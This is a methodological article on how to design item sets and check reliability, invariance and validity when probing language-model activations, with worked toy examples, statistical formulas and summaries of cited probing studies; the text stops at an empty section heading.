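# Validating internal representation structure in language models across probe sets

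## What is measured inside a model, and why the choice of items matters

Probing studies what a language model computes internally. Researchers give the model short texts, record the numbers it computes while processing them, and look for a pattern in those numbers that correlates with a property of the texts, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, or which emotion a story describes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method for image-recognition networks, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used it to study truthfulness in language models in 2023. Claims that a model contains a "truth direction" or a map of the world rest on such results. The results depend partly on the texts, so a different collection can produce a different pattern from the same model.

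A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that turns the recorded numbers into a score for the property. A *probe set* is the collection of texts, not a collection of probes. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, similarly use "probe dataset" for the labelled images on which they examine a trained network. *Item set* is a less confusing name for a probe set, and each text in it is an *item*.

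### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the running vector, known as the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take the vector at a given layer, called the *activation*, to be the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all blocks up to and including that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that several of these studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a ten-token sentence yields about 1.3 million numbers, and the researcher has to decide which to keep.

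The choice of layer can reverse a result. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of that model on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means completely reversed ordering. From layer 4 onwards, the probes scored close to 1 on new statements of the same form, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). Only the probes from the middle layers ordered both kinds of statement correctly.

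The next step is *pooling*, which reduces an item's token vectors to one. Last-token pooling keeps the final token's vector, mean pooling averages all the vectors, and max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), mean pooling dilutes a signal that appears at only a few tokens, whereas max pooling preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. In that paper's tests, last-token pooling was best at recognising environmental content, and max pooling was best at recognising social and governance content.

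Last-token pooling is common because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so only the final position can draw on the whole text. Moving the reading position by even one token can change the result. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read activations at the full stop that closes each statement. When they used the last word instead, the strongest pattern sometimes reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether true or false.

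*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 18 working pooling rules across 17 concepts and three models. The best rule reached a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for last-token pooling, but the gap was between 0.04 and 0.11 on concepts of medium difficulty. Changing how the direction was built moved AUROC by about 0.15, so the construction method deserves at least as much attention as the pooling rule.

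### From vectors to a direction

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation *h* by a weight and adds the products to get the score *w · h*. The weights *w* form a vector in activation space, which researchers call the *direction* for the property. Most papers use one of two methods to find it.

The difference of means needs no fitting:

*d* = mean(activations of positive items) − mean(activations of negative items)

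Logistic regression estimates the probability that an item is positive as 1 / (1 + e^−(*w · h* + *b*)). Fitting adjusts *w* and the constant *b* so that these probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The fitted weight vector *w* is the direction. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation before fitting and leave out *b*.

The methods can give different directions for the same items. The difference of means, *d*, ignores how widely the items within each class spread, while logistic regression accounts for it. Sadeghi and Becker note that when the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, logistic regression converges with enough data to *d* multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance, and no other score separates such classes better. Studies of language models usually have fewer items than dimensions, which makes it easier for a direction to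 separate the classes completely. When one does, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty on large weights tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the nearest items of opposite classes. Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness because an unrelated feature at an oblique angle to truth can tilt the fitted direction away from truth. The difference of means avoids this tilt as long as the unrelated feature varies independently of the labels.

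Researchers compare two directions using *cosine similarity*, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

### Eight statements in two dimensions

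Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. The first is higher by 2 when a statement about a city is true, and the second depends on the city's continent. The continent is a *nuisance*, an attribute other than the one under study that may vary along with it. Set A has one true and one false statement for each continent. In Set B, both true statements are about European cities and both false ones are about Asian cities. The activations below are invented.

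| Set | Statement | Label | Activation | Score with *d*A = (2, 0) | Score with *d*B = (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris is in France | true | (2, 3) | 4 | 13 |
| A | Rome is in Kenya | false | (0, 3) | 0 | 9 |
| A | Kyoto is in Japan | true | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 |
| A | Hanoi is in Peru | false | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| B | Madrid is in Spain | true | (2, 3) | 4 | 13 |
| B | Vienna is in Austria | true | (2, 4) | 4 | 16 |
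| B | Osaka is in Chile | false | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| B | Delhi is in Canada | false | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In Set A the true statements average (2, 2) and the false ones (0, 2), so their difference is *d*A = (2, 0) and the continent cancels out. In Set B the averages are (2, 3.5) and (0, 0.5), so *d*B = (2, 3). The model is the same in both cases, but the cosine between the two directions is 4 / (2 × 3.61) = 0.55, an angle of about 56 degrees.

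Each direction has an AUROC of 1 on the set that produced it, but the two differ in *transfer*, which means applying a probe to a new item set without refitting it. Direction *d*A still scores 1 on Set B. Direction *d*B ranks three of the four true–false pairs in Set A correctly, an AUROC of 0.75, because it scores "Rome is in Kenya" (9) above "Kyoto is in Japan" (7). Logistic regression on Set B would not have fully separated true from false statements in Set A either. Its maximum-margin direction on Set B is (1, 1), which depends less on the continent than *d*B does but still gives these two statements the same score of 3.

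Pooling all eight statements gives (2, 1.5). That direction still leans towards Europe, yet it ranks every true statement above every false one.

Real item sets mix label and nuisance in less visible ways. True statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" pair a city with a country that often appears near it in print, but when the statements contain "not", the false ones have this pairing. Marks and Tegmark measured a related quantity, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement. It correlated with truth at 0.85 for the plain city statements and at −0.63 for the negated ones. Probes trained on both sets together transferred better to other material, roughly as the balanced Set A would suggest.

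Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe trained on one kind of truth may blend a general direction with narrower ones, as *d*B blends (2, 0) with (0, 3). Their probes for factual and other ordinary truths were barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, but a single probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one. Poor transfer between two item sets is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a shared direction.

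### Three claims of different strength

The weakest structural claim is that a property *can be read out*, meaning that a probe predicts the label on items held out from training. The wording of the items alone may be enough for that. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers without a language model, using only short sequences of letters and words from published truth data. They reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, but stayed near chance on most of the other sets. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a structure as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would produce it. They also keep the probe simple, since a complicated function might do the interesting computation itself.

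High AUROC does not establish the stronger claim that the property *lies along a particular direction*. On Set B, the vector (1, 0), which represents only truth, and the vector (0, 1), which represents only continent, both score a perfect 1, yet their cosine is 0. In an image network, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the directions for 32 visual concepts from two image collections had an average cosine of about 0.08, while the average AUROC exceeded 0.85. In language models, the *wrapper*, meaning the instruction or framing text around an item, can also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements and "Answer:" after them, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those from the bare statements.

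The direction's purpose also matters. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for reading a property with directions for *steering*, or adding a vector to the activations to change the model's output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. An unqualified phrase like "the truth direction" doesn't specify which purpose is meant.

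Other papers claim that a model's representations of several concepts or items *form a particular geometry*, a pattern of distances or angles. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. Garg found that the spelling of the names alone predicts 61 per cent of the variance in world coordinates. At the scale of the world and of the United States, the published probes still explained 63 to 77 per cent of the variance that spelling did not, so the claim of a large-scale map holds up. Within New York City the probes did no better than spelling, so the claim of a street-level map has little support.

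Some papers make similar claims about the angles between truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports roughly right angles between directions from different tasks, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds no cosine above 0.31 between directions from three question sets in five models. Faults in the directions also affect the angles between them. In the toy model, the 56-degree angle between *d*A and *d*B comes entirely from the choice of cities, but someone who saw only those two directions might conclude that the model has two notions of truth.

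### Reliability, invariance and validity

Psychologists have long asked whether a test score reflects the person or the test, and Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that anyone measuring AI systems faces the same problems. Three terms from psychological testing distinguish questions that a single AUROC doesn't separate. Suppose a researcher has found a truth direction using statements about cities.

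*Reliability* is how closely a measurement's results agree when it is repeated with fresh items, prompts or samples. To test it, the researcher draws new cities in the same way, recomputes the direction and compares it with the first. If the two agree, the result was not an accident of sampling, but the sampling method may still be flawed. A hundred item sets built like Set B would all give a direction near (2, 3), which is highly reliable but partly about continents.

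*Measurement invariance* means that a score relates to the property in the same way in every group or condition. Direction *d*B is not invariant across continents in Set A. Within each continent, a true statement scores 4 points more than a false one, so *d*B orders the statements correctly. But every European statement scores 6 points more than its Asian counterpart. The midpoint cut-off from Set B, halfway between its class averages of 14.5 and 1.5, is 8. On Set A, that cut-off labels both European statements true and both Asian ones false, so half the labels are correct. Factor models, which relate many observed scores to a few underlying traits, provide a formal test of invariance.

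The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues break down more severely, because negation reverses the relation between score and truth instead of shifting it. Invariance can also depend on the type of change. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that a change of register leaves the truth direction largely intact, while negation and a change of corpus cause real failures.

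A measurement has *validity* if it reflects the *construct*, the property it is said to measure. A direction learned from statements about cities might be reliable, and invariant across continents and negation, and still track how probable a sentence is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this possibility by training probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes separated true statements from false ones on sets where truth and probability go together, but did worse than chance on sets where they oppose each other, which counts against probability as the whole explanation. Because all the statements in the study were simple and uncontroversial, Marks and Tegmark could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed". Adding more cities would not help, since separating the two takes items that most people get wrong.

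## Stating the claim and choosing the items

Before collecting data, a researcher should write one sentence naming the structure, the models and layers, and the population of items that the claim covers. For the truth example, it could read: "In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the last token of layers 12 to 16, a single direction scores true statements above false ones, for short English statements about cities, chemical elements, animals and novels." A failure on legal arguments would not refute this claim, because they are outside the population. Success on 20 statements about European capitals would cover too little of the population to establish it. A researcher who writes the sentence only after seeing the results can narrow the population to the items that support the claim.

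The claim can state a rule for choosing the layer instead of giving layer numbers, if the rule uses only training items. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests and chose the layer separately for each training set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23. Picking the layer that does best on the test items inflates the result. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four text-only classifiers, and warns that this gives the activations a small expected advantage even when they contain no signal.

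The population is the part of the claim that researchers most often leave out. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two hypothetical titles for the same brain-imaging paper. One says that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other says that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but it covers thousands of words that nobody in the study saw.

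### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Herbert Clark described this error in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his illustration, which came from the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman. Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people, and finds that they type the nouns significantly faster. Another experimenter picks different words and finds that people type the verbs significantly faster. Each result would probably replicate with new participants and the same words, but both conclusions about nouns and verbs in general are wrong.

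If typing times vary between words with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the difference between the averages of 20 random nouns and 20 random verbs will, by chance alone, have a standard deviation of 100 × √(2/20), or about 32 milliseconds. Testing more people on the same words measures that chance difference more precisely but does not reduce it.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4. They asked the model to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of mangoes and peaches, using 500 random lists per condition. On lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right 48.2 per cent of the time. The usual 95 per cent margin of error, 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*), is about 4.4 percentage points, but it covers only the random choice of lists, not the wording of the question or the choice of words to count. Moving the question from before the list to after it raised accuracy to 76.2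 per cent, and replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6 per cent. Raising the share of mangoes from 50 to 70 per cent reduced accuracy on 20-word lists but increased it on 30-word lists, so a constant correction would not fix the problem.

Statisticians call a factor *random* when the values used in a study are a sample of those that could have been used, and *fixed* when the claim concerns only the values used. Westfall and colleagues stress that a random factor's values can be carefully chosen. A chosen set of faces is still a random factor if other faces would have done as well, whereas a study that uses all ten single-digit numbers has no wider population to sample. Two factors are *crossed* when every value of one appears with every value of the other, as when every participant sees every face. One factor is *nested* in another when each of its values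 appears with only one value of the other. For example, facts are nested in topics when each fact belongs to one topic, as a fact about Paris belongs only to cities.

How much this matters depends on the number of items. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 111 people who had viewed 20 faces and three geometric shapes. The standard analysis gave a *z* score (the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty) of 3.3 for angry against fearful faces. The score fell to 0.7 when they allowed responses to vary from face to face. In another task, each person solved different arithmetic problems from a pool of over 7,000, and the average *z* fell by only 4 per cent. In the matching language condition, where nearly everyone heard the same six stories, it fell by 45 per cent. Their simulations showed that the inflation of *z* increases with more participants and decreases with more items.

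Probing is an extreme case because a model run under the same settings produces the same activations for the same text. Rerunning the items adds no information, so for a claim about one model, the items are the whole sample. For a claim about language models in general, the three or four models in a typical study are also a small sample.

### Choosing what to sample

*Defining the population* means writing an inclusion rule that someone else could use to draw a fresh set. The rule makes replication possible, but it also excludes difficult material. Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions, to study when small models refuse and when they invent an answer. Kazei dropped a fifth topic, sports, because the model answered none of its 26 questions correctly, so a probe had no correct answers to learn from. The exclusion was reasonable, but it means the findings cover only topics on which the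 model sometimes succeeds.

*Stratifying* means dividing the population by topic, format, source or language and drawing a set number of items from each part. It can break a link between the label and a nuisance variable. Many question sets combine easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, so "answered correctly" and "about an earlier event" become nearly the same label. Kazei added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and Qwen3-1.7B failed about two-thirds of them. On questions about earlier events alone, a correctness probe on the model beat the best text-only classifier by 3.0 percentage points, which was within the variation between test folds.

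Results from a stratified probe set still need to be analyzed within each stratum. ConfabQA has 143 well-known, 153 obscure and 488 recent questions, so the recent ones dominate any overall average. All 147 refusals were also to recent questions, so Kazei also compared refusals with wrong answers among recent questions only. Making the strata equal in size has a different drawback, because the overall average then reflects a mix of questions that a deployed model wouldn't encounter.

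Results can also differ by source and language. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to recognise text genres and reports a best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 on synthetic text and 0.71 on the CORE collection. CORE also has more genres, so the gap can't be attributed to source alone. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of seven models in 54 languages, found that splitting words into many tokens had an average effect of about zero. Different models' tokenisers disadvantage different languages, so a pooled average can hide effects in opposite directions.

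*Minimal pairs* differ as little as possible apart from the label. XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos used for training, contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", and a probe that reacts only to "kill" cannot separate the two. But pairs can introduce cues of their own. If every harmless reply is a stock refusal, a probe can predict the label from the stock phrases. Natural text includes the variety found in actual use, but topic, style and length all vary with the label.

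*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports results for probes for harmful replies trained on 590 generated conversations. Their average AUROC was 0.93 to 0.97 on three test sets that paired a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, but 0.74 on the one set with unrelated prompts. This difference is a reason to test on both kinds of set, though a single unpaired set can't show that pairing caused it.

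*Model-generated items* take little effort to produce and can fill cells for which no natural text exists. They may also share patterns specific to the model that generated them, and collecting more items doesn't remove those patterns. In Checkervarty's tests, probes trained on small samples from the same datasets as the test conversations were trending toward an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated imitations of the same kinds of conversation levelled off at typical values of 0.84 to 0.96. Some of the dataset items included templated refusals or text rewritten by a model, so the tests compare a target source with an imitation of it rather than human writing with model writing.

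*Crossing content with wrapper* means presenting every item in every wrapper, so that each item serves as its own control. Ball and colleagues drew new lists for each wording, which works with 500 lists, but a 30-item study that did the same could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the lists. Poulis and colleagues obtained nearly perpendicular truth directions with different wrappers, which shows how large the wrapper's effect can be. Even a fully crossed design with two wrappers provides little information about a third.

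A *family* is a group of items made from the same content, such as the paraphrases of one fact. If a family is split between the training and test sets, a probe can score well by detecting the shared content. Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, keeping each safe type with the unsafe prompts that used the same alarming words, and held out one group at a time. This is a stricter test, but with only eight groups the results are imprecise. Any two training sets also shared six of their seven groups, which makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

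Families matter in the analysis as well as in the split. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a model that, in the vocabulary of item sets, is

score = average + model effect + family effect + item effect + error

Here the model effect is fixed, while family and item effects are random. Leaving out the item effect loses the precision gained by giving every model the same questions. Writing ten paraphrases of each of 40 facts adds rows to the data file, but the sample still contains only 40 facts.

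*Holding back a whole item set* guards against probes that rely on features shared by all the training items. Tsatsos kept 2,474 prompts from other sources for testing: 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign, 655 toxic ones and 500 ordinary instructions. On XSTest, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On the held-back prompts, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmful-sounding benign prompts. Such a set usually differs from the training items in topic, style and labelling rule at once, so researchers can't tell which difference caused a drop in performance. The set also stops being held back once a researcher uses it to choose between probes.

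### How many items, and how many kinds

Checkervarty asked how many training items a probe needs and why the number varies. The study covered three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained each probe on 10 to 590 of them, with eight random draws at most sizes, and scored it on 14 test sets containing 6,462 conversations. The main results come from Gemma-3-27B-IT, with three smaller models as a check.

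To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k*)

where *A*(*n*) is the AUROC after *n* training items, *L* is the floor, *U* is the level the curve approaches and *k* sets its steepness. The *half-gain size*, *m*, is the number of items that delivers half the improvement. Its median was 22 for high-stakes and for harmful, but 164 for instruction. Concept and test set together explained 42 to 45 per cent of the variance in log *m*, while the generator, the probed model and the amount of detail in the generating prompt together explained less than 10 per cent.

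The instruction concept might simply have harder items. To test this, Checkervarty sorted the training conversations into kinds, one for each test set, and compared training on the matching kind alone with training on the full mixture. The ratio of the two half-gain sizes, *R*, is 1 when the kinds are interchangeable and equals the number of kinds when they are not. Transfer, *T*, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and scored on the others. The table gives medians for generated items before the slash and for dataset items after it.

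| Concept | Number of kinds | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixture | *R* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 4 | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful | 4 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Instruction | 6 | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

Within a kind, the three concepts need similar numbers of items, but they differ in how well one kind covers the others. Checkervarty attributes 79 per cent of instruction's extra need (on a log scale) to this difference when the items are generated, and 66 per cent when they come from datasets. Adding more items of other kinds can't compensate for a kind missing from an instruction set. Without the matching kind, the other generated kinds gave only two-thirds of the mixture's improvement for instruction, compared with 95 per cent for high-stakes.

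For *K* kinds, Checkervarty estimates the ratio as *R* ≈ 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*). For instruction with dataset items, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. With generated items it gives 3.0, well below the measured 5.3. Transfer was higher among generated items for all three concepts, so a researcher who checks coverage only on generated text will probably overestimate how similar the kinds are.

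These numbers are rough. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets with dataset items and 8 of 13 with generated ones. On a third of the learning curves that showed a real gain, the 95 per cent interval for *m* spanned more than a factor of ten, and the ordering of concepts is based on only three concepts. The practical advice is more reliable than the exact sizes. It is to list the kinds of item in the population, include every kind, and measure transfer between them before deciding how many of each to collect.

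### Testing whether surface features separate the labels

A well-planned item set can still give away its labels through vocabulary or length. The check is to train classifiers that see only the text and compare them with the probe:

1. Use the same training and test items as for the probe, with families kept together.
2. Train a logistic regression on word counts. The usual weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives less weight to words that appear in most items. Repeat with adjacent word pairs and with short sequences of letters.
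3. Train another classifier on the number of characters alone.
4. Compare the probe with the best of these on the same measure, and report the margin along with its variation between folds.
5. Shuffle the training labels and rerun the whole probing procedure, including the choice of layer, many times.

Shuffling the labels detects errors in the procedure, such as test information leaking into training, but it doesn't detect surface cues because it also breaks the link between words and labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), for example, tested a probe for ten emotions. The probe's accuracy was 10.6 per cent with shuffled labels, about the 10 per cent expected by chance, and 63.6 per cent with the real labels. TF-IDF, which uses only weighted word counts, reached 54.6 per cent with the real labels, achieving 83 per cent of the probe's improvement over chance.

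The margin by which probes beat text-only classifiers varies widely. Kazei's probes for telling refusals from wrong answers beat the strongest text-only classifier by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B, but the 2.2-point margin in Llama 3.2 3B was within the variation between folds. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 on sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses. The activation probe was better by only 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for whether a model recognises a test may also detect wording, since test questions and real requests are often worded differently.

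The text-only classifier needs as many labelled training items as the probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that TF-IDF's AUROC for toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000, so using too few labels for the classifier would have made the probe look better by comparison. The classifier also needs to be tested on held-back sets. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. This is better evidence for the probe than outperforming the classifier on the synthetic conversations would be.

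A strong text-only result means that this item set can't show whether the probe relies on words, so new items are needed. A weak result doesn't rule out reliance on text features such as word order, because word counts miss them.

Some researchers instead test whether the two classes differ significantly in length or word frequency, and treat a non-significant result as proof that they match. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) examined 86 articles in one neurolinguistics journal that described known properties of their items or participants. Of these, 58 reported significance tests on those properties, and 47 took a non-significant result as evidence of matching. With 20 items per class, a test at the 5 per cent level detects a difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. The test also concerns the population of possible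 items, whereas a probe can exploit any difference among the items actually used. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the classes as closely as practical, reporting the size of the remaining differences, and including those properties in the final analysis.

### A worked design: 4 topics × 3 formats × 2 labels

Suppose the researcher wants to test the truth claim from the start of this section. The topics are cities, elements, animals and novels. The formats are a plain statement, a negated statement and a question followed by an answer, and each item is either true or false. The design therefore has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells.

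For each topic, the researcher selects 30 facts and links them in 15 pairs whose answers can be swapped. One pair gives the true plain statements "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in Peru" and the false ones "Paris is in Peru" and "Lima is in France". Each word therefore occurs equally often in true and false items, and the two classes have the same average length. Repeating this in all three formats produces a family of 12 items from each pair, which gives 60 families and 720 items in total, with 30 items per cell.

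| Comparison | Items | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false within one topic and format | 30 and 30 | Words, average length, topic, format | Truth, together with how familiar the pairing is |
| True–false difference in plain and in negated statements | 240 and 240 | Facts, topics | Whether the score follows truth or the familiar pairing |
| True–false difference in plain statements and in question–answer items | 240 and 240 | Facts, topics | The effect of format |
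| True–false difference in two topics | 180 and 180 | Formats, balance of labels | Topic, together with any other difference between the two sets of facts |

The negated statements separate truth from familiarity because negation moves the familiar pairings to the false items, as in Marks and Tegmark's city statements. Dropping the awkward-sounding negated truths would bring back a correlation between label and wording that the probe could learn.

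All 12 items in a family must stay on the same side of a split. If only "Paris is in France" went into the test set, the remaining plain statements would contain "Paris" once and "France" once, both times in a false item. A word-count classifier would tend to call the test item false, and its accuracy could fall below chance, making the probe's margin over it look larger than it is. Holding out three families per topic gives 144 test items and 576 training items, while holding out one topic at a time gives 180 test items and 540 training items.

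Format comparisons are more precise than topic comparisons because all 60 families appear in every format, while each topic has only 15. If the true–false difference varies between families with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two topics has a standard error of *s* × √(2/15), or 0.37*s*. Putting every item in a second wrapper would double the number of activations without reducing the standard error, but doubling the number of facts per topic would reduce it to 0.26*s*. Even then, four topics are too few to estimate how much topics in general vary, so the claim should still name all four.

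## Measuring the structure reliably within one item set

A low cosine between the directions from two item sets can mean that the model represents the two kinds of item differently, or that both directions are mostly noise. Suppose the direction for cities in the truth design has a cosine of 0.40 with the direction for elements. That number is hard to interpret until the researcher knows how similar the city direction is to one computed from other cities.

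### Splitting the items in half

The simplest check is to split one item set randomly into halves, estimate the direction in each half, and take the cosine between the two directions. As in a train–test split, each family stays within one half, so the 60 families of the truth design become two groups of 30. A single split gives a noisy estimate, so researchers average over many. The spread across splits is not a standard error, because the splits reuse the same items.

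Each half contains only half the items, so this cosine understates the reliability of the full set. Write the estimated direction as *d* plus an error, where *d* is the direction that an unlimited supply of such items would give. Let *V* be the expected squared length of the error for the full set. The reliability is then

*R* = |*d*|² / (|*d*|² + *V*)

Halving the number of items doubles the squared error to 2*V*. The errors in the two halves are independent and cancel in the dot product, so the split-half cosine is about *c* = |*d*|² / (|*d*|² + 2*V*). Rearranging gives

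*R* = 2*c* / (1 + *c*)

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which psychologists use for tests split into halves. A split-half cosine of 0.60 implies a reliability of 0.75 for the full set. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the same formula to scores from halves of people's written answers and treats reliability as undefined when the halves don't correlate positively.

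For a difference of means, the split-half cosine depends on a single quantity. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives

*c* ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*D*

where *n* is the number of items per class, *D* is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the within-class standard deviation of a typical coordinate. Varshney measured ρ for harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, using 256 prompts per class. It ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers, and the split-half cosines ranged from 0.98 to 0.99, within 0.001 of the formula. Harmful and harmless prompts from two different collections are easy to separate, however. With ρ = 6, the formula gives κ = 6 and a cosine of only 0.60 for the same number of prompts.

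### Why bootstrap cosines are too high

Bootstrap resampling draws a new set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, and re-estimates the direction. Repeating this a few hundred times gives an interval for a quantity such as a mean cosine. Many papers also report the average cosine between each bootstrap direction and the full-sample direction as the direction's stability. This average overstates stability because the two directions share items. A resample of 32 pairs contains about 20 distinct pairs, and the errors in those pairs also affect the full-sample direction.

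If the items contain no signal, each pair's difference vector is pure noise, and in a space with thousands of dimensions these vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The full-sample direction averages all *n* vectors equally, while the bootstrap direction weights each by how often the resample includes it. The average squared weight is 2 − 1/*n*, so the cosine between the two directions is about 1/√(2 − 1/*n*). For 32 pairs of pure noise, this cosine is about 0.71, while the split-half cosine is about zero. When there is some signal, the same argument gives 1/√(1 + (1 − *R*)(1 − 1/*n*)).

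| Reliability *R* | Split-half cosine | Bootstrap cosine with full-sample direction, 32 pairs | Cosine of full-sample direction with *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

These figures apply to differences of means. Repeated items don't change a maximum-margin probe, so on the same pure noise its bootstrap cosine would be √0.64, or 0.80.

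Shared data also raises agreement between estimates in published results. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates how sharply each mathematics question separates strong from weak language models. Estimates from two disjoint halves of 102 models had an average rank correlation of 0.61, but estimates from each half correlated at 0.87 with those from all 102 models, which include that half. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) estimates a direction for the preferences that 941 users share. Estimates from repeated train–test splits of those users' data had a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.37 for estimates from disjoint halves of the users.

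The scores from those two halves nevertheless correlated at 0.92 on new data, and each direction predicted preferences about equally well. A direction can change considerably in dimensions where activations hardly vary without changing the scores much. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores of two probes is

*w*₁·*Cw*₂ / √((*w*₁·*Cw*₁)(*w*₂·*Cw*₂))

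whereas the cosine leaves out *C*. The score correlation is the relevant figure for a claim that a property can be read out. Claims about a particular direction, or about angles, need the cosine.

Neither measure rules out nuisance variables, as Set B showed. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports median bootstrap cosines close to 1 for nearly all of its chemical-property directions, but these don't rule out nuisance variables either.

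### Correcting a cosine for noise

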